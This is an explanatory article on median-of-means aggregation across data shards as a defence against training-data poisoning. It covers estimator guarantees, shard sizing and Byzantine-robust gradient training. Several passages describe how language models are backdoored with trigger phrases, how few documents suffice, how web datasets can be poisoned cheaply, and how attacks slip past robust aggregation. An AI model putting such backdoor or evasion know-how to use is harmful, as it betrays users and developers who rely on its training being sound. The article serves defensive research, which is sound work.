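# Median-of-means aggregation across data shards as a defence against training-data poisoning

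## Poisoned training data, shards and medians

Median-of-means aggregation across data shards is a way of training a machine-learning model on data that an attacker may have tampered with. The developer splits the training set into shards, computes an average, a gradient, or a whole trained model on each shard alone, and then combines the results by median or vote. The median cannot move far while most of the shard results are sound. The technique comes from statistics, and researchers have since applied it to image classifiers and language models. Its protection depends on how many shards the attacker's documents reach and whether those documents change the models trained on those shards.

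### Poisoning and backdoors

Anyone who can write some of a model's training data has some influence over its behaviour. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data, and sorts such attacks by their aim. Availability poisoning makes the model worse overall, and developers usually notice the drop in accuracy. Targeted poisoning changes the output on a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In the earliest example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them, and the classifier then put any image with the patch into the attacker's class.

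In a language model, the trigger is typically a phrase. It might, for example, make the model produce gibberish or comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor because a tester who does not know the trigger never types it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained both backdoored and clean models. At 4 billion parameters, the backdoored models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and the clean model averaged 58.3%.

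Training a language model has two broad stages, which expose it to poisoned data in different ways. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, most of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the pretrained model further on a much smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as examples of good answers to instructions.

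*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how training sets grew from thousands of carefully curated examples to billions of samples crawled from the internet, too many to check by hand. Many image datasets are lists of web links, and some of the linked domains have expired, so anyone can buy those domains and change the content they serve. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two popular datasets this way for $60.

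Fine-tuning sets are smaller and better guarded than pretraining sets. Hu and colleagues treat them as usually privately curated and safe. Souly and colleagues are less confident of their safety because outside contractors often supply the data and an attacker could infiltrate those contractors, though they note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less. For sharding, the size of the set matters as much as its safety, because it is much more practical to fine-tune many models on parts of a small dataset than to pretrain many models on parts of the web.

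### Why one wild value ruins a mean and spares a median

The five measurements 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 have a mean of 6 and a median, or middle value, of 6. If an attacker replaces the 8 with 1,000, the mean jumps to 204.4 but the median stays at 6. If the attacker replaces the 4 instead, the sorted list becomes 5, 6, 7, 8, 1,000 and the median moves to 7. A single replacement can move the median by at most one place along the sorted honest values, however extreme the new number is. Replacing the 4 with a million pushes the mean above 200,000, but the median is still 7.

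If the attacker replaces two values (the 4 and the 5), the median rises to 8, the largest genuine value. Replacing three lets the attacker set the median to 1,000 or any other value. An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of the data that must be corrupted to push its estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean of n values it is 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows. For the median of five values it is 3/5, and for large n it approaches one half. No sensible estimator does better than one half in general, because once the attacker controls most of the data, nothing in the data shows which values are genuine.

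The breakdown point only describes when an attacker can move the median without limit. Below it, an attacker can still move the median within the range of the honest values, which does more damage when those values are far apart. If the measurements had been 4, 5, 6, 70 and 800, replacing the 4 with 1,000 would have moved the median from 6 to 70. A median therefore protects well only when the clean values are close together. This is one reason to compute the median of averages of many data points, since those averages vary less than the points themselves.

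In statistics, contamination means bad data mixed in with good. In the standard model, each data point comes from the clean distribution P with probability 1 − α and from some other distribution Q with probability α, so the sample follows (1 − α)P + αQ. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, apply this model to language-model pretraining. They trained models at a range of poison rates and measured their perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is higher the worse a model predicts a text, and its relative rise grew roughly as a power of α. They measured general quality but not whether a backdoor worked, and a backdoor can work while general quality barely changes, as the benchmark scores above show.

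The mixture model also assumes that bad points land at random. A real attacker may be able to choose where they land, so a guarantee against poisoning has to hold for the worst choice.

### Shards, medians and votes

A median over single documents cannot produce a language model, because a single document has no output to take the median of. The developer therefore splits the training set of n documents into k shards of m = n/k documents each, with every document in exactly one shard, and trains a separate model, called a shard model, on each shard. A poisoned document can then influence only one shard model, and all the guarantees in this field depend on that fact.

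When the shard results are numbers, such as averages or single coordinates of a gradient, the developer takes their median. When they are labels or tokens, the developer counts votes. Deep Partition Aggregation, for example, is a defence that trains a classifier on each shard and returns the most common answer. Vassilev and colleagues credit Cretu and co-workers with an earlier use of voting, in which models trained on subsets of the data voted on which training examples to discard before the main training began.

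With two classes coded as 0 and 1 and an odd number k of shard models, the majority vote is the median of the models' outputs. If five shard models output 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, the sorted list is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and its middle entry is 1, which is also the majority answer. The two always match because the middle entry is 1 exactly when more than half the entries are 1. Like other medians, the vote is harder to corrupt when the shard models agree. If 101 shard models split 61 to 40 with no attacker present, an attacker needs to change only 11 of them to reverse the result, compared with 51 if the vote had been unanimous.

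The analogy between voting and the median is weaker with more than two classes, because labels have no natural order and so no meaningful median. If cat, dog and horse are numbered 1, 2 and 3, the median of two cats, one dog and two horses is dog, the label with the fewest votes. A vote still makes sense, but the winner may get well under half of it. Suppose 100 shard models split 40, 35 and 25 among three labels. An attacker who moves three votes from the leader to the runner-up makes the runner-up win, 38 to 37. Each vote moved this way closes the gap by two, so the result is safe only if the gap exceeds twice the number of changed votes. A language model picking its next token chooses among many thousands of options, so the winning token may have only a thin plurality. Having mostly clean shards is enough for two classes when the clean models agree, but it may not be enough for a next-token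 vote.

### Touched shards and flipped shards

A shard is touched if it contains at least one poisoned document, and flipped if its model gives the output the attacker wants. The number of touched shards can differ greatly from the number of flipped shards.

An attacker with r poisoned documents can touch up to r shards by placing one document in each. Ten poisoned documents that fall at random into ten shards touch about 6.5 of them on average, a majority, whether each shard has a thousand documents or a billion. Flipping a shard is harder than touching it, because a shard model trained on one poisoned document among a million good ones may well behave exactly as it would have without it.

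A certificate is a proof that a given output stays the same for any poisoning of up to a stated number of documents. The usual sharding certificate counts touched shards and treats every one of them as lost. It has to, because the proof covers any content the attacker might write, and nobody has a useful general theorem about how little one document can do to a neural network. An actual attack succeeds only through flipped shards. (A clean shard model can also give the attacker's output by plain mistake. That costs the defender a vote all the same, and the certificate allows for it through the size of the winning margin.)

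An output without a certificate may still be safe in practice, perhaps by a wide margin. Experiments are the only way to measure that margin, and their results cover only the attacks tested.

### Twenty tokens per parameter

How many shards a developer can split a corpus into depends on how much text each shard model needs. The usual yardstick is about 20 training tokens per parameter (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model). It comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), who studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They estimated that a 1-billion-parameter model should be trained on 20.2 billion tokens, and a 10-billion-parameter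 model on 205.1 billion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, a model four times its size that had used the same computation, and people now call a model trained at this ratio "Chinchilla-optimal".

The best ratio of training tokens to parameters stays near 20 across model sizes because two exponents in the fitted formula for a model's error are almost equal, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025). One exponent belongs to a term that shrinks with parameters, and the other to a term that shrinks with tokens. If the exponents differed much, the best ratio would change as compute budgets grew.

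Developers now typically use far more than 20 training tokens per parameter. The rule minimises error for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model for much longer because it is cheaper to run. Meta's Llama 3 8B had roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. A table from the research group Epoch AI puts EXAONE 4.0 32B, a model from July 2025, at about 437.

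If Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens were split into 100 shards, each would hold 14 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of 700 million parameters, a hundredth of the original size. Training all 100 models would take about a hundredth of the original computation, but each would be far weaker than the original. Llama 3 8B looks more promising, because its corpus would divide into about 95 shards that each held 20 tokens per parameter for a model of the full 8 billion parameters. The shard models would be as large as the original, but would lose whatever the original gained from the extra text.

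### Two ways to state an attacker's budget

Researchers state the size of an attack either as a fraction of the training data, α, or as a number of documents, r. For a corpus of n documents, r = αn, so the two measures are interchangeable when n is fixed. The choice matters when n changes, because the same α then corresponds to a different r.

Researchers long measured poisoning budgets as a fraction of the training data. Carlini and colleagues cite attacks that worked at rates as low as 0.001%, and Hu and colleagues give their budgets as 0.1% of the corpus or less. But a fixed fraction means more documents as the training set grows. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 600 million parameters trains on 12 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is about 12,000 pages of 1,000 tokens each. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% is 260,000 pages. For this reason Anthropic, whose researchers worked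 on the Souly study, calls it unrealistic to assume that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Souly and colleagues backdoored models of both sizes with 250 documents each, and they argue for counting documents rather than percentages.

Document length complicates the count of poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues set their budget in tokens, and Anthropic remarks that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could always make it longer. Under a sharded defence, a longer page is still one document in one shard, so it may flip that shard more reliably but doesn't affect the others.

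The value of sharding also depends on whether an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed fraction of the training data. If flipping any shard model takes a fixed number of documents, c, an attacker who can target particular shards needs more than ck/2 documents to flip a majority of the k shards, and that number rises with each added shard. If it instead takes a fixed fraction of the shard's data, say 1%, the same attacker can flip half the shards by poisoning 0.5% of the whole corpus, however many shards there are. That is half of what the attacker would need against a single model trained on everything. A near-constant count is therefore the more favourable case for a developer who shards, though it is bad news for one who trains a single large model.

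## The median-of-means estimator and what its guarantee assumes

Median-of-means was introduced long before poisoned training data was a problem. Nemirovsky and Yudin published it in a 1983 book on optimisation, and Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani introduced it independently in 1986, according to Laforgue, Staerman and Clémençon (2020) in *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers*. The estimator shuffles n numbers, splits them into k shards of m = n/k numbers each, averages each shard, and takes the median of the k averages as its estimate of the mean. For now, each document contributes a single number.

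Statisticians value the method mainly for heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are rare but large enough to shift an ordinary average substantially. Suppose n numbers are drawn independently from a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With probability 1 − δ, their ordinary average lies within σ/√(nδ) of μ, and for some distributions this bound can't be improved much. For a failure probability of one in a million, the margin is 1,000σ/√n. Median-of-means with 111 shards reduces it to about 21σ/√n.

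Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, give a short proof of the estimator's guarantee. Each shard mean averages m independent values with standard deviation σ, so its own standard deviation is σ/√m. By Chebyshev's inequality, it falls more than 2σ/√m from the true mean μ with probability at most 1/4. The median of the k shard means can be that far off only if at least half of them are. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a count of independent events strays far from its expected value, shows that this happens with probability at most e^(−k/8), or about 4 in a million for 100 shards.

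The argument holds whatever makes a shard mean bad. On average, at most a quarter of the shard means are bad by chance, and the guarantee requires more than half to be good, so it can still hold if an attacker corrupts some of the others.

### What ten changed documents can do

The guarantee's margin depends on what the attacker can do. Under random contamination, each document is independently corrupted with probability α. Under additive contamination, the attacker inserts r documents with any content but cannot influence which clean documents the sample contains. Under adversarial contamination, the attacker reads the clean sample, then replaces up to r documents of their choice with any content. An attacker on the web usually falls between the last two, because they can easily add pages and can replace clean pages by buying an expired domain, but cannot delete arbitrary pages.

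In *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, De Juan and Mazuelas (2025) prove a guarantee against adversarial contamination. Their proof starts with the k shard means before the attack, sorted from smallest to largest. Each changed document sits in exactly one shard, so r changed documents alter at most r of these means. Each altered mean moves the median by at most one place in the sorted list, so the median after the attack lies between the clean shard means ranked ⌈k/2⌉ − r and ⌈k/2⌉ + r, where ⌈k/2⌉ is k/2 rounded up. Both ranks have to exist, which requires k > 2r, or equivalently k > 2αn.

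Suppose r = 10 of n = 1,000 documents are poisoned, and the documents are split into k = 25 shards of 40. The clean median is the 13th smallest shard mean. After the attack, the median lies between the 3rd and 23rd smallest clean shard means, whatever the ten documents contain. With 20 shards there would be no guarantee, because ten poisoned documents could corrupt half of them.

So far this is only counting. It would hold for any k numbers computed on separate shards, including the outputs of neural networks, and this is the part of the theorem that the sharding defences inherit. Knowing the rank of the median does not say how far it is from μ, though, and the second half of the proof needs probability. The clean shard means are k independent draws from one distribution, so the sorted means should lie near the matching percentiles of that distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the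 attacked median lies between the quantiles at levels 1/2 − s and 1/2 + s, where

s = r/k + √(log(2/δ)/(2k)).

The term r/k is the share of shards the attacker can alter, and the square root is an allowance for chance. Their sum must be below 1/2.

The example does not meet the theorem's condition. The attacker's share of the shards is 0.4, which leaves only 0.1 for clean shards whose means are far from μ by chance, and with 25 shards no meaningful value of δ fits. The median still lies between the 3rd and 23rd clean means, but the theorem does not bound its distance from μ. Using 40 shards of 25 documents would reduce r/k to 0.25, and the bound would then hold with probability up to about 98.6%. The range containing the median would also narrow. If the shard means are roughly normal, the 3rd and 23rd of 25 typically lie about 0.20σ either side of μ, while the 10th and 30th of 40 lie within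 about 0.14σ. Smaller shards have noisier means, but in this example the reduction in the attacker's share more than makes up for the added noise.

### The error bound

For any distribution with finite variance, de Juan and Mazuelas turn this into a bound on the error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|estimate − μ| ≤ Cσ(√(log(2/δ)/n) + √α).

The first term is the ordinary error from having only n documents, and it shrinks as the corpus grows. The second is the error added by the attack. If the attacker controls a fixed fraction of the data, √α does not change as n grows, and no estimator can avoid an error of this order for every finite-variance distribution. If the attacker instead controls a fixed number r of documents, √α equals √(r/n), so a corpus four times as large halves it.

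The √α factor comes from the number of shards, k. To keep a clean majority, k has to grow in proportion to r, so each shard holds a number of documents proportional to 1/α, and their mean has a standard deviation proportional to σ√α. Laforgue and colleagues describe the same tradeoff, in which median-of-means can discard outliers but its accuracy falls to that of a single clean shard.

The theorem sets the number of shards k to the larger of log(2/δ)/(1/2 − 1/γ)² and γαn, rounded up, for a constant γ above 2 and at most 2.5. At γ = 2.5 these are 100·log(2/δ) and 2.5r, where r is the number of poisoned documents. For 95% confidence, k must then be at least 369, and r increases k only once it reaches 148. The bound covers α up to 0.4, but at α = 0.4 k equals n, so each shard holds one document and the estimator is the plain median. Much of this range is therefore unusable for anyone who needs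 large shards.

The proof's formula gives a constant C of about 135 at γ = 2.5, so at α = 0.1% the guaranteed error is more than 4σ, which is too large to be useful. De Juan and Mazuelas say they were looking for the rate at which the error grows, not the smallest constant. To test the rate, they drew a million numbers from a heavy-tailed distribution, replaced the largest αn with copies of the smallest, and repeated this 100 times for each setting. The error grew in line with √α, which supports the rate in the proof.

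When the data have light tails, so that extreme values are very rare, a smaller error is possible, but median-of-means achieves only part of the improvement. De Juan and Mazuelas show that, apart from the usual sampling error, the error has two terms that move in opposite directions as the shard size m grows. One is about α√m, because poison can reach a larger fraction of the shards when each shard is larger. The other is about 1/m, because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean, and averaging over more documents makes the distribution less lopsided. The two terms are equal at m = α^(−2/3), where each is α^(2/3). For some light-tailed distributions, no choice of k does better.

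At α = 0.1%, ignoring constants, √α is about 0.032 and α^(2/3) is 0.01. The trimmed mean, which limits the influence of extreme values before averaging, achieves an error of about 0.003 when the tails are as light as the normal distribution's. Someone who only needed to average light-tailed numbers might well prefer it, but sharding's counting step also works for things other than averages.

### Why the breakdown point is so low

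A median of single documents has a breakdown point of about one half, while that of median-of-means is about k/(2n). Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The attacker puts one huge number M into each of ⌈k/2⌉ shards. This moves each of those shard means by about M/m, which the attacker can make as large as they like by increasing M. The median then moves with the corrupted means.

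In the example with 25 shards, corrupting 13 of the 1,000 documents (1.3%) is enough to move the estimate arbitrarily far, whereas a plain median of the same 1,000 numbers would stay bounded with 499 of them corrupted. Median-of-means tolerates less corruption because it averages within each shard first, and one bad value among the m in a shard can ruin that shard's mean. Spoiling half the shards therefore takes only about k/2 documents, which is k/(2n), or 1/(2m), of the data. With k fixed, this fraction falls towards zero as the corpus grows, but the number of documents the attacker needs stays the same.

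One repair is to replace the mean inside each shard with a more robust estimate. Li and colleagues use one that gives less weight to outlying values, but it can be very inaccurate on skewed data. In one of their simulations, with 1,000 uncontaminated numbers from a skewed distribution, the ordinary mean missed the true mean by 0.21 on average and their estimator missed it by 2.46, because it gave too little weight to large values that were genuine.

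When each shard's result is a mean of unbounded numbers, an attacker can corrupt it by changing a single number. A single poisoned document does not necessarily corrupt a model trained on a shard, so k/(2n) is a worst case for shard models, and a real attack may need far more documents.

### How large a shard can be

The condition k > 2r also limits shard size. Substituting k = n/m and r = αn gives n/m > 2αn, so m < 1/(2α). If the attacker holds 0.1% of the documents, each shard must contain fewer than 500.

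Random contamination allows somewhat larger shards than adversarial contamination. A shard of m documents stays clean with probability (1 − α)^m, which must exceed 1/2 for most shards to be clean. So m must be below log 2/(−log(1 − α)), or about 0.69/α when α is small. At α = 0.1% the limit is about 693 documents, which is 39% above the adversarial limit because some bad documents land in the same shard by chance.

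If each shard's chance of staying clean is just above one half, the method gives little assurance unless there are many shards. With α = 0.1% and m = 500, that chance is 61%. By Li and colleagues' formula, the probability that clean shards fail to form a majority is then at most about 10% with 100 shards, and less than one in ten billion with 1,000.

Very small shards would satisfy either limit easily, but their means are noisy. Laforgue and colleagues add that as k grows, the estimator turns into the plain median, which is generally a poor estimate of the mean. They also point out that the true α is usually unknown. A defender can plan for a higher value and accept a looser bound.

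These limits leave enough data in each shard to estimate an average, but far too little to train a useful language model. A shard of 500 pages, at 1,000 tokens per page, contains half a million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 25,000 parameters, which could not write a sensible paragraph. The limit is much looser if the attacker has a fixed number of documents, because the bound m < n/(2r) then grows with the corpus.

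### How many shards a random scattering touches

The worst case gives the attacker one touched shard for every poisoned document. Random placement gives fewer. A document that falls into one of k shards at random misses any particular shard with probability 1 − 1/k, and r such documents all miss it with probability (1 − 1/k)^r. Adding up over the k shards, the expected number touched is

k(1 − (1 − 1/k)^r).

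For ten documents and 25 shards this is 8.4, compared with ten in the worst case. The formula treats each placement as independent. If every shard has exactly m documents, the chance that a given shard stays clean is slightly different, and de Juan and Mazuelas show that it is at most (1 − α)^m.

Souly and colleagues backdoored their language models with 250 documents each. The same number would touch the following shares of a sharded corpus:

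| Shards (k) | Touched on average, random placement | Touched when the attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92 (92%) | 100 (100%) |
| 500 | 197 (39%) | 250 (50%) |
| 1,000 | 221 (22%) | 250 (25%) |
| 5,000 | 244 (5%) | 250 (5%) |

Placing documents in shards at random helps the defence most when there are about as many poisoned documents as shards. When there are many more shards than poisoned documents, two poisoned documents rarely land in the same shard, so the attacker contaminates nearly as many shards as they would by choosing where each document goes. Contaminating half of k shards takes about 0.69k poisoned documents on average under random placement, compared with k/2 when the attacker chooses the shards.

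Whether an attacker can target particular shards depends partly on the developer. If the developer assigns documents to shards by a secret random draw after the attacker has written them, the attacker controls the documents' contents but not their placement. The formula for random placement then applies even to a clever attacker, but only as an average. If the attacker can predict the assignment, the worst case applies.

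### Which documents have to be independent

In *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, Lecué and Lerasle (2017) divide a dataset into outliers and informative data. They assume nothing about the outliers, which may depend on each other and on the informative data, and may be chosen to do as much damage as possible. They always assume that the informative data are independent, though these data need not all come from the same distribution.

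The guarantee assumes that the clean documents are independent, because most clean shard means have to be accurate. Lugosi and Mendelson's proof uses independence twice. Within a shard, the errors of independent documents partly cancel, so the mean of m documents has standard deviation σ/√m. Between shards, independence makes it unlikely that half the means are inaccurate at once.

Even slight dependence between documents can make a shard's mean much less accurate. Suppose any two documents in a shard have a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice by looking at them. The mean of a shard of 10,000 documents then has a standard deviation of about 0.1σ, compared with 0.01σ under independence, so it is about as accurate as the mean of 99 independent documents. If the correlation runs through the whole corpus, the shard means also tend to err in the same direction, and so does their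 median.

Median-of-means does not require fully independent data. Lovas and Tukora (2026), in *Robust Nonparametric Methods for α-Mixing Sequences via Median-of-Means*, study sequences in which nearby observations may depend on each other but the dependence fades with distance, as in sensor readings or financial returns. They cut the sequence into consecutive blocks and replace Hoeffding's inequality with one that holds under fading dependence. The chance of a bad estimate still goes to zero as data accumulate, but more slowly than for independent data.

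Lovas and Tukora also allow an adversary to corrupt whole shards, and they have checked this part of the argument in the proof assistant Lean. If a clean shard mean has probability ε of missing by more than the tolerated error, the estimator tolerates fewer than k(1/2 − ε) corrupted shards out of k. With 100 shards and ε = 0.1, the limit is fewer than 40 corrupted shards rather than fewer than 50, because about ten clean shards will miss by too much anyway. Dependence among the clean documents raises ε, so the estimator tolerates fewer corrupted shards.

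Documents also have to be assigned to shards without regard to their values. For example, six zeros and three nines have a mean of 3. If someone sorts these numbers before cutting them into three equal shards, the shard means are 0, 0 and 9, and their median is 0. A random shuffle would almost always give the right answer here, because 81 of the 84 ways to place the three nines give a median of exactly 3.

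Shuffling also partly corrects for dependence between documents. For a fixed corpus, random shards are random samples from it, so their means cluster around the corpus average, however much the documents resemble one another. That average may be some distance from the true mean of the documents' source. But a defender against poisoning mostly wants to recover the result the clean corpus would have given, and a random partition provides most of the independence needed for that.

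### Clustered poison and copied poison

The bound assumes nothing about how poisoned documents relate to one another, so it holds even if an attacker makes them identical or coordinates them. They affect the bound only through the number of shards they fall in, so clustering them weakens the attack. If all ten poisoned documents in the 25-shard example fall into the same shard, they alter one shard mean, and the median stays between the 12th and 14th clean means. If they are spread over ten shards, they could move the median anywhere from the 3rd to the 23rd.

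Ng, Berrett and Yu (2026), in *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination*, quantify this for the best possible estimator. In their model, each server holds a batch of data, and with some probability the whole batch is bad. If a fraction α of batches is bad and the clean data have finite variance, the unavoidable squared error from contamination is of order α/m, where m is the batch size. If an adversary instead scatters the same fraction of bad documents, it is of order α. Clustering therefore divides the squared error by about m, so with 500 documents to a shard the error itself falls by a factor of about 22. These rates omit constants and logarithmic factors, and the paper does not analyse median-of-means itself, but the direction agrees with the simple count.

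When copies of a poisoned document are spread over many shards, each copy counts as one poisoned document against the budget r. The theorem still holds, but a defender can easily misapply it by counting distinct texts instead of copies. One poisoned page that 13 other websites reproduce can end up in 14 of 25 shards, which is a majority.

### How far web text fits

Web corpora contain many duplicates. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, reports duplicates from repeated crawls of the same site, near-copies of pages on different sites, and boilerplate. Removing duplicates cut the model's web data from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, so taking n to be the raw document count would have overstated the number of distinct documents about fourfold.

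Deduplication helps a sharded defence in two ways: it removes repeats among the clean documents and merges identical copies of a poisoned one. But deduplication is often incomplete. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) points out that FineWeb, a widely used web corpus, still contains many duplicates because its makers deduplicated each crawl snapshot separately. A page that is kept in ten snapshots can therefore appear ten times in the corpus.

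Pages from a single site are a harder case, because they can share an owner, a style and a subject without being copies. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) describes an Armenian corpus in which one news site supplied 743,867 documents, or 17.0% of the total. The same project flagged 22.4% of its Armenian documents as near-duplicates but only 0.9% of a Russian collection from the same crawler, so the amount of copying in one corpus is a poor guide to the amount in another.

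An attacker who controlled a site that large would hold 17% of the documents. With pages assigned to shards at random, most shards would stay clean only if each held at most three documents. Keeping all of a site's pages in one shard would confine the damage to that shard, but it would also make the clean shards less alike.

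## Median-of-means applied to gradients during training

The shards that the theorem allows are each too small to train a language model. One solution is to train a single model on all the shards together and take the median of their gradients at every training step. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which the model's error changes fastest. Even a shard of 500 pages can supply a usable, if noisy, gradient. The median then has to be computed over vectors that may have billions of entries.

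### Byzantine gradient descent

Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, designed such a method for training spread over many machines. A central server coordinates w workers, each of which holds its own part of the data. Up to q of the workers may be Byzantine, meaning that they can send the server anything at all, know everything about the system, and collude. Each round has four steps:

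1. The server sends the current parameters to every worker.
2. Each honest worker computes the average gradient over its own data and sends it back.
3. The server, which has divided the workers into k fixed groups, averages the gradients within each group.
4. The server takes the geometric median of the k averages and moves the parameters a small distance against it.

The data held by one group form a shard, so the last two steps apply median-of-means to vectors instead of single numbers. With k = 1 the method is ordinary averaging, and with k = w it is a median of the workers' gradients.

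The geometric median of a set of points is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, whereas the mean minimises the total squared distance. It is as if every point pulled on the median with the same force, however far away it was, and the median rested where the pulls cancelled. A gradient a million times too long therefore pulls no harder than an ordinary one. If a fraction β < 1/2 of the points is bad and the rest lie within a distance R of the true gradient, the geometric median lies within 2(1 − β)/(1 − 2β) × R of the true gradient. This bound is 3R when a quarter of the points are bad and 11R when 45% are.

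A simpler alternative is the coordinate-wise median, which is the median of each parameter taken separately. It takes little compute, but it can lie outside the convex hull of its inputs. For example, the coordinate-wise median of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0, 0), which is outside the triangle they form, whereas their geometric median is the triangle's centre.

### What the theorem needs, and what dimension costs

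The condition on faulty workers is 2(1 + ε)q ≤ k ≤ w, where ε is any small positive constant. This is the scalar theorem's condition k > 2r with a little slack, counting workers instead of documents. With 1,000 workers, 10 of them faulty, 25 groups of 40 are enough, since at least 15 groups contain no faulty worker.

If k is close to its minimum, the distance between the learned parameters and the best ones is of order √(dq/n), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of documents. Without any attack, the best achievable order is √(d/n), so ten faulty workers (q = 10) increase the distance by a factor of about 3, ignoring constants. Chen and colleagues suspect that better analysis could reduce this factor.

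The dependence on d comes partly from a problem that the scalar estimator does not have. After the first round, the parameters depend on what the attackers sent, so the honest data are no longer independent of the parameters at which the workers evaluate their gradients. The proof handles this by showing that most shard gradients are accurate at every possible setting of the parameters at once. Up to constants, this requires each shard to have more than d·log m documents, where m is the number of documents in the shard.

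A language model falls far short of this condition. At 20 tokens per parameter and 1,000 tokens per page, a 13-billion-parameter model trains on 260 million pages, so even a single shard containing the entire corpus would have only one page for every 50 parameters. The theorem also assumes that the error is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with one lowest point), which a neural network's error is not.

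Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, drop the bowl assumption and prove that training with either median converges to a point where the gradient is zero. They instead require the true gradient to be much longer than the typical noise in one worker's gradient. With 20 workers, 6 of them faulty, their formulas require it to be about 13 times longer for the geometric median and 3.7 times longer for the coordinate-wise one. This condition is hard to satisfy for long because the noise adds up over all d parameters and the true gradient shrinks as training converges.

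In tests on small image classifiers where 6 of 20 workers sent large random vectors, averaging failed. Training with the geometric median went as if there had been no attack, and training with the coordinate-wise median was only slightly slower. But large random vectors are about the easiest attack for a median to reject. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) cites attacks from 2019 and 2020 that get past standard robust rules. The 2019 attack keeps its false gradients within the honest workers' normal spread. The paper concludes that changing the aggregation rule is not enough for provable robustness.

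### Faulty workers and poisoned documents

Chen and colleagues considered federated learning, where the workers are people's phones and an attacker takes over some of them. Their theorem also covers poisoned data, provided at most q workers ever hold any and the rest hold independent samples from one clean distribution.

When a developer trains on web text, all the workers belong to the developer and follow instructions, but some of the documents are poisoned. If the developer shuffles 250 poisoned documents over 100 workers, about 92 workers receive at least one. No grouping of the workers leaves a majority of the groups clean, so the theorem gives no guarantee, even though the poisoned fraction α of a 260-million-page corpus is about one in a million.

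The median also rejects little in this case, because no worker's gradient stands out. Suppose five workers' gradients for one parameter are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and poison adds 0.5 to each. The mean and the median both move from 6 to 6.5. Any shift that all the workers share moves either kind of median by the same amount.

In language-model training, workers compute each gradient on a small batch of text, whereas in Chen and colleagues' method they use all their data. This difference seems to help. If each step processes 2 million tokens, the 13-billion-parameter model takes 130,000 steps, and 250 poisoned documents appear in at most 250 of them, usually in one worker's batch at a time. Nearly all the workers are then clean at every step. However, the median still lets small shifts through. Moving all w workers' gradients by some amount moves the median by the same amount, so a small shift in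 one randomly chosen gradient moves the median by 1/w of that shift on average, as it would the mean. The median limits only shifts that are large compared with the spread of the honest workers' gradients, and a poisoned document does not need a shift that large to have an effect.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, analyse both kinds of corruption together. In their model, f of the w workers hold entirely poisoned data, and every worker also has b poisoned documents among the s that it holds. The unavoidable excess error is then of order

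(f/w)·ζ²/μ + (b/s)·σ²/μ.

Here ζ² measures how much the honest workers' data differ from one another, σ² measures how much gradients vary between documents on the same worker, and μ measures how steeply the error rises away from its minimum. If the poison is spread evenly over honest workers, f is zero and b/s equals α, so the error is of order ασ²/μ regardless of the number of workers.

To reach this optimum, the server must combine the workers' gradients with a coordinate-wise trimmed mean, and each worker must do the same with the gradients of its individual documents. The workers' step takes a lot of memory for a large model, because each worker needs a separate gradient for every document, and one gradient for 13 billion parameters occupies 26 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The result also covers only attacks meant to raise the overall error, so it doesn't cover backdoors, which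 barely change that error.

An attacker who can only write documents isn't always much weaker than one who controls a worker. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove that for a broad class of personalised federated systems, in which each user has their own model, data poisoning can reproduce any attack on gradients.

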